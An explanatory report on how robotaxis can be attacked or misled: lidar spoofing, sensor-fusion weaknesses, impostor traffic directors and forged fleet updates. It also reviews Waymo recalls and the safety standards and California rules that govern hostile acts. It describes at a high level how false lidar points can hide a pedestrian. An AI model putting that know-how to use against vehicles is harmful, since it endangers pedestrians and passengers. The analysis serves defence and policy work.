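Most defences compare a suspicious reading with something the attacker has not changed, such as another sensor. If false lidar points clash badly with the camera image, the software can normally recognise the attack, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles*. The same article describes research from 2022 in which carefully placed points passed this check. A camera shows an object's direction well but measures its distance poorly, so the comparison does not always reveal a false lidar distance. According to Cosmos' *Warning*, the research suggested using cameras that see in three dimensions and sharing data with nearby cars.

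The car can also compare a reading with earlier ones, because a pedestrian cannot vanish between two frames and a car cannot jump 4 metres sideways. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites two methods that detect lidar attacks by looking for such inconsistencies. They should work best when an attack begins after the car has already detected the object. Sato and colleagues began their attack from so far away that the car might have no earlier detection to compare with.

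Another check is whether a reading is physically plausible. For example, a solid wall should block the lidar's view of everything behind it, but a false wall may not. Maps help with permanent features. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even if someone has hidden the sign from its cameras. But maps do not show pedestrians, and a car that is wrong about its position will look up the wrong part of the map.

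Signal authentication works at the sensor. Pulse fingerprinting rejects most pulses that lack the lidar's own pattern, and varying the timing of the pulses defeats the attack that produced the false wall. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and the security benefit is a side effect. A more complex pattern would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or would leave less power for detecting distant objects.

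Combining sensors does not help if one of them dominates the result. Suppose the lidar puts an object at distance $x_L$ with a typical error of $\sigma_L$, and the camera puts it at $x_C$ with a typical error of $\sigma_C$. A standard way to combine them gives more weight to the more precise sensor:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_L/\sigma_L^2 + x_C/\sigma_C^2}{1/\sigma_L^2 + 1/\sigma_C^2}$$

Suppose the lidar is normally accurate to 0.1 metres and the camera to 2 metres. A pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead. The camera measures this correctly, but a false signal makes the lidar report 60 metres. The lidar has 400 times as much weight as the camera, so the combined estimate is 59.9 metres and the car drives on.

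A plausibility check should catch a disagreement of 40 metres, but it would not show which sensor is wrong. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports something close, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian, but can stop the car by creating a false object in just one. If the car brakes only when both agree, false objects are harder to create and real ones are easier to hide. Developers of commercial systems combine sensors in more complicated ways and do not publish the details, but they can't avoid this trade-off.

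*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* recommends extra lidars because an attacker would have to deceive them all at once. Sato and colleagues doubt that this would help much. Lidars that scan the same area interfere with each other, so a single lidar probably covers each part of the scene, and several attack devices could work together. They also consider the fusion of different kinds of sensor "far from being sufficient" as a defence at present. They want developers to add checks that detect when a lidar's data has become unusable, which should be fairly easy because their hiding attacks leave a distinctive random pattern. The car could then slow down, which would protect a hidden pedestrian but also help an attacker who only wanted to stop the car.

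None of these studies confirms a spoofing attack on a robotaxi in service, but they were designed to test attacks rather than find real cases, so they cannot rule one out. Evidence of a real attack would probably be in a company's private logs.

### Real orders that the car did not follow

The failures with human instructions happened on public roads, and none involved an attacker. The police officers and road works were real.

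On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic and leave an empty stretch of road ahead. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it eventually stayed back with the other traffic. It was unclear whether anyone was inside the car.

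Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California. The first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He could work out what the officer wanted, so written rules for the manoeuvre would not have helped him much.

The day before, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report. The department called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Its spokesman cited both incidents but attributed that finding to the repeated entry into active construction zones. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles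 safely before the order is lifted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company suspended freeway trips in other states too but still operates on ordinary streets. It said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. In May it took its cars off freeways to investigate how they behaved around construction sites, and in July it filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that a car may drive through a construction zone at speed because it fails to recognise the zone or gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Yet Waymo counted another eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. It then tightened the limits on where its cars could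 drive, but three more cases followed on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on the company's next recall.

Robotaxis drove past traffic cones that legitimately closed some of those lanes. They have also stopped for cones placed without authority. Protesters immobilised Cruise cars with cones, and a man in Denver still traps Waymo cars with them. Requiring the cars to obey cones more strictly would protect road workers, but it would also make the trick in Denver work more reliably.

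### The officer who disappeared from view

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a person directs traffic. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Such recalls don't require a visit to a garage, because the remedy is new software or a limit on where the cars go.

The recall over manually controlled junctions followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo told regulators this was the only collision it had linked to the fault. The company began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on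 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and AutoSpies.

The car had recognised and obeyed the order, but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Most of the consumer cars in Wang and colleagues' tests could remember traffic signs that were no longer in view. Signs are simpler to remember because they stop mattering when the car drives past. An officer's order lasts until the officer changes it, and the officer may walk away without doing so. A car that forgets an order too soon may drive into cross traffic, and one that remembers it for too long will block the junction until remote staff intervene.

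### An impostor with a raised hand

Hogan asks what happens if the person who waves a robotaxi through a red light is not a police officer. The press accounts of the recall do not explain how the updated software would tell an officer from someone in a high-visibility vest.

Suppose the chance that an order is genuine is $g$. Ignoring a genuine order does harm $D$, and obeying a false one does harm $I$. Obeying is the better choice on average when

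$$g\,D > (1-g)\,I$$

If one in a thousand people directing traffic were an impostor (an invented figure), the car should obey unless obeying a false order would do more than 999 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one. That suggests obeying nearly everyone, but the proportion of impostors would rise if people learned that robotaxis obey anyone with a raised hand.

The harm from misjudging an order also depends on what the order tells the car to do. Stopping for an impostor usually delays the trip by a minute or two, while ignoring a real officer's order to stop could kill someone. A car should therefore need very little proof before it stops, and more before it drives through a red light or into a closed road. It should keep checking for cross traffic even when a genuine officer waves it through, because officers can miss an approaching car.

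This policy protects other road users better than it protects passengers. It lets anybody stop the car, but people can already do that by standing in front of it. An impostor who can redirect the car is a greater worry, because he could send it down an empty side street with someone inside. The car could require stronger evidence before leaving its planned route, such as a patrol car with its lights on, or confirmation from a remote agent who has spoken to the police. Waiting for either would delay the car in a real emergency, when officers want it to move at once.

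An impostor in a convincing uniform can fool a human driver too, but the driver can ask him a question or notice something odd about him. A trick that works on one Waymo will probably work on the others, because they run much the same software.

### From one car to the whole fleet

Someone who spoofs a sensor or poses as a policeman has to be close to the car. Sato and colleagues' equipment reached about 110 metres and could track one lidar at a time. A misleading sign might affect every car that passed it, but only at that spot. An intruder inside the company's systems could be anywhere and reach cars in many cities at once.

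The harm an attacker could do would depend on which system he broke into. Through a link that carries only advice, he could mostly delay or misdirect cars, though sending false answers to hundreds at once could leave them stopped at junctions, much as slow answers did in the San Francisco blackout. A link that carries driving commands, like Tesla's, would give him more ways to do harm. A false software update would be worse than either, because it could alter the program that determines which advice the car rejects.

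A legitimate change can reach a whole fleet within a day, as Waymo showed in April 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars failed to stop for a flooded stretch of road. The company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps that same day, and all 3,791 affected vehicles had the update by the end of the day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A letter from NHTSA confirms the date. This speed makes the streets safer when the update is sound, but it would leave very little time to notice a problem if an intruder controlled the same channel.

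Releasing software gradually gives engineers more time to watch the first few cars and halt the update if those cars misbehave, whether because of a bug or an intruder. But a car waiting for a safety fix keeps driving with the fault. The fix for hand signals took about seven weeks to reach every car, though the reason for the slower pace isn't public.

The usual protection against a forged update is a digital signature. The car installs only software that the company has signed with a secret key, which stops a forger but not a dishonest employee or a thief who has the key. A cautious driver or a better lidar would not prevent such attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 155 both cover how to manage these risks.

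Suppose an attack on one car has a 1% chance of injuring someone. The same attack on 4,488 cars would injure about 45 people on average, so it would deserve as much attention as the attack on one car even if it were several thousand times less likely. The injuries would also happen at once, while stopped cars blocked the streets that ambulances needed. In the blackout, nearly all the stopped Waymos eventually drove on by themselves, but if an intruder disabled the driving software, people might have to retrieve thousands of cars by hand.

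## Which standards apply, and where does each stop?

Seven documents cover parts of the problem, but none specifies how well a robotaxi must be protected against attackers. Six are voluntary standards or guidance. The seventh, UN Regulation 155, is law in the countries that apply it, but it covers only cybersecurity.

Several of these standards divide hazards by cause. If a lidar reports a wall that isn't there and the car brakes hard, the relevant standard depends on what produced the false reading. ISO 26262 covers a broken circuit, ISO 21448 covers steam from a manhole, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers someone at the roadside with a laser.

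### When a part fails

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The 2018 edition is still current, although ISO has circulated a draft to replace its part on software. ISO (2022) summarises the aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from "malfunctioning behaviour".

The method starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and grade three things: how badly it could injure someone (severity, S1 to S3), how often the situation comes up (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). The grades determine how strict the development process must be, on a scale from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the numbers gives the same answer:

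$$S + E + C = 7,\ 8,\ 9,\ 10 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{A, B, C, D}$$

A lower total calls only for ordinary quality management.

Suppose a lidar fault could make a robotaxi brake hard in city traffic. A crash from behind could cause serious injuries that people would probably survive (S2). The car is in traffic on almost every trip (E4). Nobody on board can override the brakes, and the driver behind has little time to react (C3). The three ratings add up to 9, so the developer must meet the requirements for level C.

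The exposure grade in ISO 26262 doesn't work for deliberate attacks because it measures how often a situation arises by itself. Somebody who wants a rear-end collision can wait until a lorry is close behind the taxi. An attack also need not involve a fault. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, so it doesn't cover a car that stops, as designed, for a man with a hammer.

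### When nothing has failed

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that do what their designers specified and still cause danger. It attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or a sensor or algorithm that isn't good enough, such as a camera that low sun can blind.

Developers first identify the hazards, then look for the conditions that could trigger them, including weaknesses in the planner. They improve the function or restrict where it operates. They test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring after launch. The remaining risk has to meet an acceptance criterion. One example in the standard is a limit of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, though the standard doesn't specify X.

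This approach suits some of the failures that attackers exploit. Wan and colleagues froze planners with cardboard boxes and parked bicycles. The planners were mostly running as written, but their rules were too cautious. Where a stopped car creates a hazard, a developer could treat the freeze as a functional insufficiency. The standard also covers remote assistance that can lead to a hazard, such as the wrong advice that led a Waymo to pass a school bus illegally.

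The ISO standard is harder to apply to hostile people. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that a developer can be expected to anticipate, and its introduction extends this to misuse by "other road participants". But its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. A note also excludes intentional changes to how the system operates from foreseeable misuse.

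A driver who brakes in front of a robotaxi to cause a crash falls between these statements. He acts deliberately, but he isn't using the robotaxi, so it is odd to say he violates its intended use. The developer has to deal with hard braking anyway, because innocent drivers brake hard too. It is less clear that the developer must consider a driver who searches for the gap and timing that the car handles worst.

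The next edition may not settle this. It entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and ISO lists it with the same exclusions.

### When someone attacks the electronics

ISO and SAE International, an engineers' association, published ISO/SAE 21434 in 2021. It sets out how to manage cybersecurity for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from the first design until support ends. Its central procedure is a threat analysis and risk assessment, which lists attack paths and rates their feasibility and impact:

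1. The team lists what needs protection, such as accurate lidar data, and the damage that would follow if an attacker compromised it.
2. It rates that damage from negligible to severe, for safety, money, operation and privacy.
3. It works out how somebody could carry out the attack and rates how feasible each path is.
4. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

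One way to rate feasibility is to give points for everything the attacker needs, so a higher total means a harder attack. The example below scores the false lidar wall twice, once for a research team like that of Sato and colleagues, which develops the attack itself, and once for a hypothetical attacker who buys a ready-made device. The points are illustrative because companies can choose their own scale.

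| What the attacker needs | Researchers develop the attack | A buyer uses a ready-made device |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Competent: 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy, from the roadside: 1 | Easy, from the roadside: 1 |
| Equipment | Purpose-built: 7 | Specialised but on sale: 4 |
| **Total** | **34** | **9** |

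Suppose a total of 25 or more means very low feasibility, and 13 or less means high feasibility. The impact is "major" in both cases, since a crash from behind could seriously injure someone. A typical scoring matrix would then rate the risk 1 for the researchers' attack and 4 for the buyer's.

The car is the same in both columns, but a team that reasonably accepted the risk at 1 would have to reconsider it once the device went on sale. A threat analysis can therefore go out of date even if the car doesn't change. The points also measure only how hard the attack is, not how many people want to carry it out.

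Breaking a window with a hammer would score close to zero on every criterion in this method, which means the highest possible feasibility. But the standard covers only the car's electronics, so the team doesn't have to score an attack on a window.

The boundary is less clear for a forged road sign or a misplaced traffic cone, which changes what the sensors detect without touching the car. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) adapts the definition of cybersecurity from ISO/SAE 21434 and adds that it can include "malicious modifications to the driving environment". A company could therefore analyse the cone as a security threat, but the definition doesn't require it to.

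UN Regulation 155 makes similar work a condition for selling cars. Before a national authority approves a new vehicle type, the manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer must also show that it has assessed and managed the risks to that vehicle type. An annex lists threats to consider, including false messages sent to the car and attacks through the company's own servers. After approval, the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

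The regulation doesn't require companies to use ISO/SAE 21434, although they commonly do so to show that they comply. An authority can refuse approval if it finds the protection inadequate, but neither document sets a measurable level of resistance to spoofing that every car must meet.

### The safety case and the hostile pedestrian

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, announced the current third edition in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Philip Koopman worked with UL to develop the first edition.

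A developer who uses UL 4600 writes a safety case and checks it against long lists of topics called prompt elements. The lists are not exhaustive, so UL expects developers to add whatever else matters for their vehicle and its operational design domain.

The UL standard covers hostile people more explicitly than the ISO documents do. The scope published by UL (2023) includes risks from "accidental and malicious physical acts" by occupants, pedestrians and other road users. Clause 1.5, reproduced in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), adds reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. One of the scope's examples is a crowd in the street at a fire, where people ignore normal road rules and the injured are calling for robotaxis. The crowd isn't hostile, but a developer who has worked through that example has considered how the car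 behaves when people surround it.

Clause 1.5 leaves most of information security to other standards. It requires a security plan and includes prompts on security problems that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. The safety case itself therefore covers a person smashing a camera. It also partly covers a false lidar object created with a laser, because the scope includes "misleading data provided by sensors", but the defence against the laser belongs mostly in the security plan.

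UL 4600 also covers remote driving only in part. It covers how the car responds to a remote driver's commands, but not whether remote driving is safe overall, because that depends on a human. If Tesla's staff remotely drove a passenger away from an attacker, the standard would cover whether the car carried out their commands properly, but not whether they could see well enough to avoid running over the attacker's foot.

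Even for topics in scope, UL does not require the car to keep providing full service. The developer must consider each topic and argue that the risk is acceptable. One way is to exclude a situation from the operational design domain, but then the developer must argue that the exclusion doesn't create too much risk. In UL's example, a developer may exclude snow, but snow can still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developer must explain in the safety case what the car will do. The developer might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and that unforecast snow is rare enough where the car operates to make such stops acceptable.

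A company could try the same argument for hostile crowds. It could keep cars away from announced protests, then argue that a car caught by an unexpected crowd would stop and wait. But an attacker may want the car to stop, which is not a concern with snow. Weather records can also show that snow is rare, but it is harder to show that attacks are.

### The ethical exclusion

UL (2020) announced that the first edition of its standard set no requirements for "any ethical aspects of product behavior". The current edition explicitly omits specifics on ethical issues, such as how to resolve questions of acceptable risk and how to compare the severity of different kinds of loss. A similar exclusion covers liability and how much risk society should accept.

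Waymo's staff faced the problem of comparing losses when they refused to move Fulop's car. UL 4600 does not specify how a developer should weigh an attacker's safety against the passengers'.

UL still says that a safety case should refer to the excluded topics where they are relevant. On a fair reading, a company whose cars wait while somebody attacks the windows should therefore at least record this choice. It can get help with the reasons from other sources, such as ISO 39003, which gives guidance on ethics.

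### Getting out on demand

According to its list of changes, the second edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) added a requirement in clause 7.3.1.2 to allow an authorised operator or occupant "unconditional on demand and safe egress" from the car.

"Unconditional" presumably means the software must not make a passenger finish the trip or wait for staff approval before she gets out. "Safe" presumably means the car must first stop where she can step out without being hit. On an ordinary trip, a car can meet both requirements by pulling over and unlocking its doors.

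During an attack, letting the passenger leave at any time conflicts with protecting her. If the door opens as soon as she asks, she may step out next to a man with a knife. If the car keeps it shut until the street is safe, the exit is no longer unconditional. A sensible compromise would be to warn her about what the cameras can see and unlock the door if she still wants to leave. This would also let her out if the car were on fire. Waymo's advice to stay inside is compatible with this compromise, as long as the car doesn't enforce it.

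The summary of the change doesn't mention getting back into the car, which was the problem for the women in San Francisco whose Waymo locked behind them. The current scope leaves ordinary door operation and child locks to existing practice, so a developer would probably have to raise this problem unprompted.

### AI components and the driving system as a whole

Two newer ISO documents connect the older standards. One of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), deals with AI components in a vehicle, mainly those built with machine learning. It covers wrong or inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Its published scope does not mention attackers.

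The introduction to the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 describes the document as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The document leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level standards. It gives developers principles for building their own argument rather than detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, according to the introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for such requirements.

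The draft's annexes include sections on robust learning and on data that differs from a model's training data. Both could help when somebody alters a road sign. But a model that handles rare signs well may still fail against an attacker who searches for a sign that fools it, as Burbano and colleagues did.

ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, covers automated driving as a whole, from choosing an acceptable risk, through design and testing, to monitoring on the road. It describes how to assemble the results into a safety case. It also includes an example of how to organise a robotaxi service, an example of instructions for first responders, and a section on monitoring cybersecurity after launch.

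Some of its definitions matter for attacks. "Harm" means physical injury or damage to someone's health, so slashing a tyre is not harm in itself but an "incident", a wider term that includes property damage and near misses. A minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of an incident. It is doubtful that stopping reduces that risk when attackers surround the car, and a developer could use this definition to argue that a car stopped in this way has not reached a minimal risk condition.

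The ISO document exempts any driving system that was already operating or under development when it was published. This exemption is wide for robotaxis, because Waymo was carrying passengers years earlier. A company may still follow the document for an exempt system, but it doesn't have to.

### Three events compared

The table shows how far each document covers three events: a false lidar object, a driver who brakes to cause a crash, and a man who blocks the car and breaks a window. "Covered" means that a company using the document has to deal with the event, not that the car will handle it well. The "partly" entries are judgements, and another reader might classify some of them differently.

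| Document | False lidar object | Driver who brakes to cause a crash | Man who blocks the car and breaks a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 26262** | Not covered: no fault (definition of functional safety) | Not covered: no fault | Not covered: no fault |
| **ISO 21448** | Not covered: cybersecurity threats excluded (clause 1) | Partly: other road users in scope (introduction), deliberate abuse excluded (clause 1) | Partly: a person in the road is in scope (introduction), deliberate abuse excluded (clause 1) |
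| **ISO/SAE 21434** | Covered: threat analysis (clause 15) | Not covered: no attack on electronics (scope) | Not covered: no attack on electronics (scope) |
| **UN Regulation 155** | Covered: risk assessment for the vehicle type (paragraph 7.3) | Not covered: not a cyber threat (paragraph 2.2) | Not covered: not a cyber threat (paragraph 2.2) |
| **UL 4600** | Partly: misleading sensor data in scope, security details left to a plan (clause 1.5) | Covered: malicious acts by other road users (scope, item f) | Covered: physical attacks (clause 1.5) and exit (clause 7.3.1.2) |
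| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Partly: wrong AI output in scope, attackers not mentioned (scope) | Partly: only if an AI component misjudges the braking (scope) | Not covered: the AI detects him correctly (scope) |
| **ISO/TS 5083** | Partly: outlines cybersecurity considerations (clause 1) | Partly: conflicts with other road users (definition 3.6), intent not mentioned | Partly: property damage counts as an incident (definition 3.16), attacks on passengers not mentioned |

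A company could also use IEEE 2846 to set the hardest braking it expects from other cars, but that standard does not address the driver's motive either.

Most known attacks on robotaxis involve blocking or damaging the car, but only UL 4600, a voluntary standard, clearly covers those. By contrast, the false lidar object is the only one of the three events that two documents fully cover, and one of those is the regulation with legal force.

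### A topic to consider and a level to meet

For hostile acts, these documents almost entirely require a company to consider a topic rather than set a level of performance that the car must reach, so none of the "covered" entries guarantees a result. UL stated in 2020 that UL 4600 defined no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard's current scope still leaves the acceptable level to others.

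UL 4600 doesn't set a required rescue time. Two companies could address every relevant prompt in the standard and claim that their risk is acceptable, yet offer passengers different protection. One might argue that locked doors and a phone line are enough, because attacks are rare and the police usually come. The other might hire crisis specialists who can watch the cameras and find a way out. An assessor might find the first company's argument weak, but could not reject it for failing to meet a rescue time.

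A performance level, by contrast, might require that in 95 of 100 staged attacks, the car or its staff get the passenger away within two minutes without injuring anyone. These figures are invented, but such a test would give a clear result and let outsiders compare companies.

ISO 26262 comes closest to using such numbers. For its strictest grade, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of components. Attack rates are harder to predict, partly because a video of one attack can encourage others.

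This is a fair reason to avoid a fixed limit on the number of successful attacks, but a weaker reason to avoid staged tests, which measure the response and don't depend on how often attacks happen. In UL's announcement, Koopman defended the safety-case approach because it gives developers flexibility while the technology changes quickly. That makes sense for the choice of sensors or software, but a passenger's need to get away from an attacker will stay the same as the technology changes. A test of whether the passenger can get away could still leave developers free to choose the design.

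How much the flexibility weakens the standard depends partly on who checks the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide written by a principal contributor and last updated in September 2021, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The company need not show the safety case to the public. A passenger could therefore learn that her taxi's maker claims to conform to UL 4600 without learning what the maker assumed about attacks on the car.

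### What is compulsory

The ISO and UL documents are not binding by themselves, but one can become binding if a regulator makes it a condition of a permit or a carmaker writes it into a supplier's contract. A company that ignores them may also find it harder to persuade a court that it was careful.

UN Regulation 155 applies in countries that have adopted it under a UN agreement on vehicle approval. In the European Union, it has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to practically all new cars since July 2024. The United States is not a party to that agreement, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so the regulation does not bind Waymo, Tesla or Zoox in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Austin. A company seeking approval for a robotaxi in Europe would have to show how it protects the car from hackers, but not how it protects passengers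 from physical threats by people outside the car.

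## What do regulators and criminal law require?

California requires a robotaxi company to describe how it will respond to hostile people, but not to prove that the response works. Reporting rules in the United States and elsewhere centre on crashes, so a company may not have to report an attack that doesn't involve a crash. Criminal law forbids most of what attackers do, but the decision to prosecute can depend on whether anything on the car broke.

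### A plan for hostile people

Two agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them.

The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) sets the passenger rules. It requires a company that wants to carry people without a driver to file a Passenger Safety Plan explaining, among other things, how it will "respond to unsafe scenarios outside and within the vehicle, such as hostile individuals". The commission therefore foresaw attacks like the one on Fulop about five years before it happened.

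The plan must also explain how passengers can get in and out safely, how they can contact the company during a ride, and how quickly the company expects to respond when they ask to speak to someone. The company chooses that response time itself, and answering the intercom quickly does not by itself get the car moving.

San Francisco's transport agencies had asked the commission to go further, by requiring each plan to demonstrate "reasonable methods" of reducing foreseeable risks and by demanding changes if public review found weaknesses. The commission made the plans public and open to comment, but it declined to set targets. Companies had argued that nobody could choose sensible targets for a service that had never run at scale. This was a fair point in 2020, when the commission had not yet issued any permits for its driverless pilot programme, but it is much weaker now that Waymo gives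 hundreds of thousands of rides a week. The commission said it would reconsider targets once the industry had matured.

The split between the agencies is awkward for a passenger under attack. The commission refused to set a goal for how well the cars drive because the DMV already deals with that. The commission is therefore responsible for what a support agent tells the passenger, while the DMV is mostly responsible for whether the car may edge past a man at the window.

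### What Waymo filed in 2026

Waymo submitted its latest plan on 28 January 2026 so it could serve more of California and add a new vehicle, the Ojai. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved it on 14 August. According to the disposition, the plan describes how Waymo responds to "adverse events" inside and outside the car, and how it trains first responders. It also describes a new on-screen prompt for passengers who urgently need support, and a tool that lets agents arrange a replacement car when something interrupts a trip.

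Riders can now sound the horn as well, but the letter describes this only as a way to find the car at pickup. Watson could not sound the horn when his car was attacked, and he might have wanted to use it to attract help.

The commissioners vote on a company's first plan, but staff normally handle updates, checking whether the new version meets the requirements of the 2020 decision. That decision sets no target for getting a passenger away from an attacker, so Waymo had to describe its procedures but did not have to show that they achieve a particular result.

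Staff can ask questions, and on 1 May they asked for more information about children travelling alone and riders' safety during major disruptions. They did not ask for more about hostile people, although the Fulop attack had happened in January.

The only two protests, from San Diego's transit system and its taxi committee, did not raise the subject either. They raised concerns about blocked trolley tracks, taxi drivers' jobs and the lack of local control. Staff ruled that these were policy objections outside the scope of the review. Waymo pointed out that neither protester had questioned whether the plan was adequate.

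Plans also change little from one city to the next. When Waymo added Los Angeles in 2024, its revised plan differed only slightly from the original, according to a draft of the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle*, which opened the commission's current review of its rules. The original procedures may have suited any city, or they may have been so general that no city would have required a change.

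### The decision of December 2026

The first results of that review appeared on 4 September 2026, when Baker proposed changes on behalf of the commission in *Track 1A Decision* (2026). The commissioners voted 5–0 on 3 December to adopt a version of them, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

Baker's draft kept the duty to plan for hostile people and mainly changed when a company has to update its plan. A company would have had to add the risks to passengers at airports before its first driverless airport trip, or within 30 days if it already served an airport. A new type of vehicle would also have required an updated plan.

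The final decision may be less strict. Teslarati describes the airport procedure as a simple email confirming the airport's permission, which suggests that the commissioners dropped the extra planning. For new vehicles, the article mentions an updated passenger notice but not an updated safety plan.

The questions most relevant to attacks are still open. The CPUC acknowledged in its draft order that it had no rules specifically for remote customer support agents, the people who spoke to Fulop and Watson. It asked whether to require training for them and set minimum staffing levels or response times. It also asked how to prevent assault when strangers share a driverless ride, and whether plans need extra emergency measures when a passenger books through another company's app. Such a passenger might not know whose support line to call.

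Baker's draft explicitly deferred only one issue, the transport of unaccompanied children. The commission opened the review in August 2025 and intended to finish the whole review within 18 months, by early 2027. A minimum response time would give Californian passengers a measurable commitment, but only about how soon somebody answers.

### Emergency lines and a bill with deadlines

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted regulations that extend safety and oversight requirements for every class of autonomous vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The regulations require safety cases, and parts of them take effect in stages, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. The DMV already had strong powers over driving, and in November it used them to bar Waymo from freeways.

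Since 1 July 2026, state law has also required manufacturers of driverless cars to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Each car must have a two-way voice device that lets nearby officials talk to a remote human operator. Both requirements come from a 2024 law, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026). The law also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

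That last power could keep more robotaxis from driving into a riot, but it does little for one that a crowd has already surrounded. The voice device helps an officer who has reached the car, but Fulop and Watson needed help before any officer arrived. A police dispatcher might use the telephone line before then. Waymo ran such a line before the law required it, and first responders complained of very long waits and staff who could not solve the problem.

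SB 1246, a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese, would go much further. It would require:

- one remote assistant or remote driver for every five robotaxis, at all times;
- a technician at the scene of an incident within 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time;
- the removal of a car that blocks a traffic lane within 5 minutes if it can drive, or 30 minutes if it needs field staff or a tow truck;
- an emergency steering wheel and brakes that first responders and trained staff can readily use.

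With one remote worker for every five cars, Waymo would need 600 on duty for its 3,000 cars instead of about 70, although the bill covers only cars in California. The technician's 20-minute deadline would run from when the company learned of an accident that caused injury or damage, or received a request from a first responder or a 911 centre. A technician who met the deadline could still have reached Watson ten minutes after his attackers left.

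The five-minute limit is harder to apply. Watson's car was in a traffic lane and could presumably still drive, but a man was holding its bumper. The bill allows exceptions and can't sensibly be read as requiring the car to run him over. The emergency steering wheel would need some protection, because an attacker who got inside the car might try to use it.

Police chiefs, firefighters and unions supported the bill, while Zoox, Aurora and several industry groups opposed it. Three Senate committees passed it in April and May, by votes of 8 to 3, 9 to 3 and 5 to 2. On 18 May it was awaiting a vote in the full Senate, so its deadlines were not yet binding.

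### Reporting an attack when nothing has crashed

Under the 2020 decision, companies must report the total number of complaints and incidents to the CPUC every quarter, with the causes and any money they paid out. An attack could count as an incident even if the car never hit anything. But the decision left staff to work out the categories. A total also does not show how long a passenger was trapped or what the company did about it.

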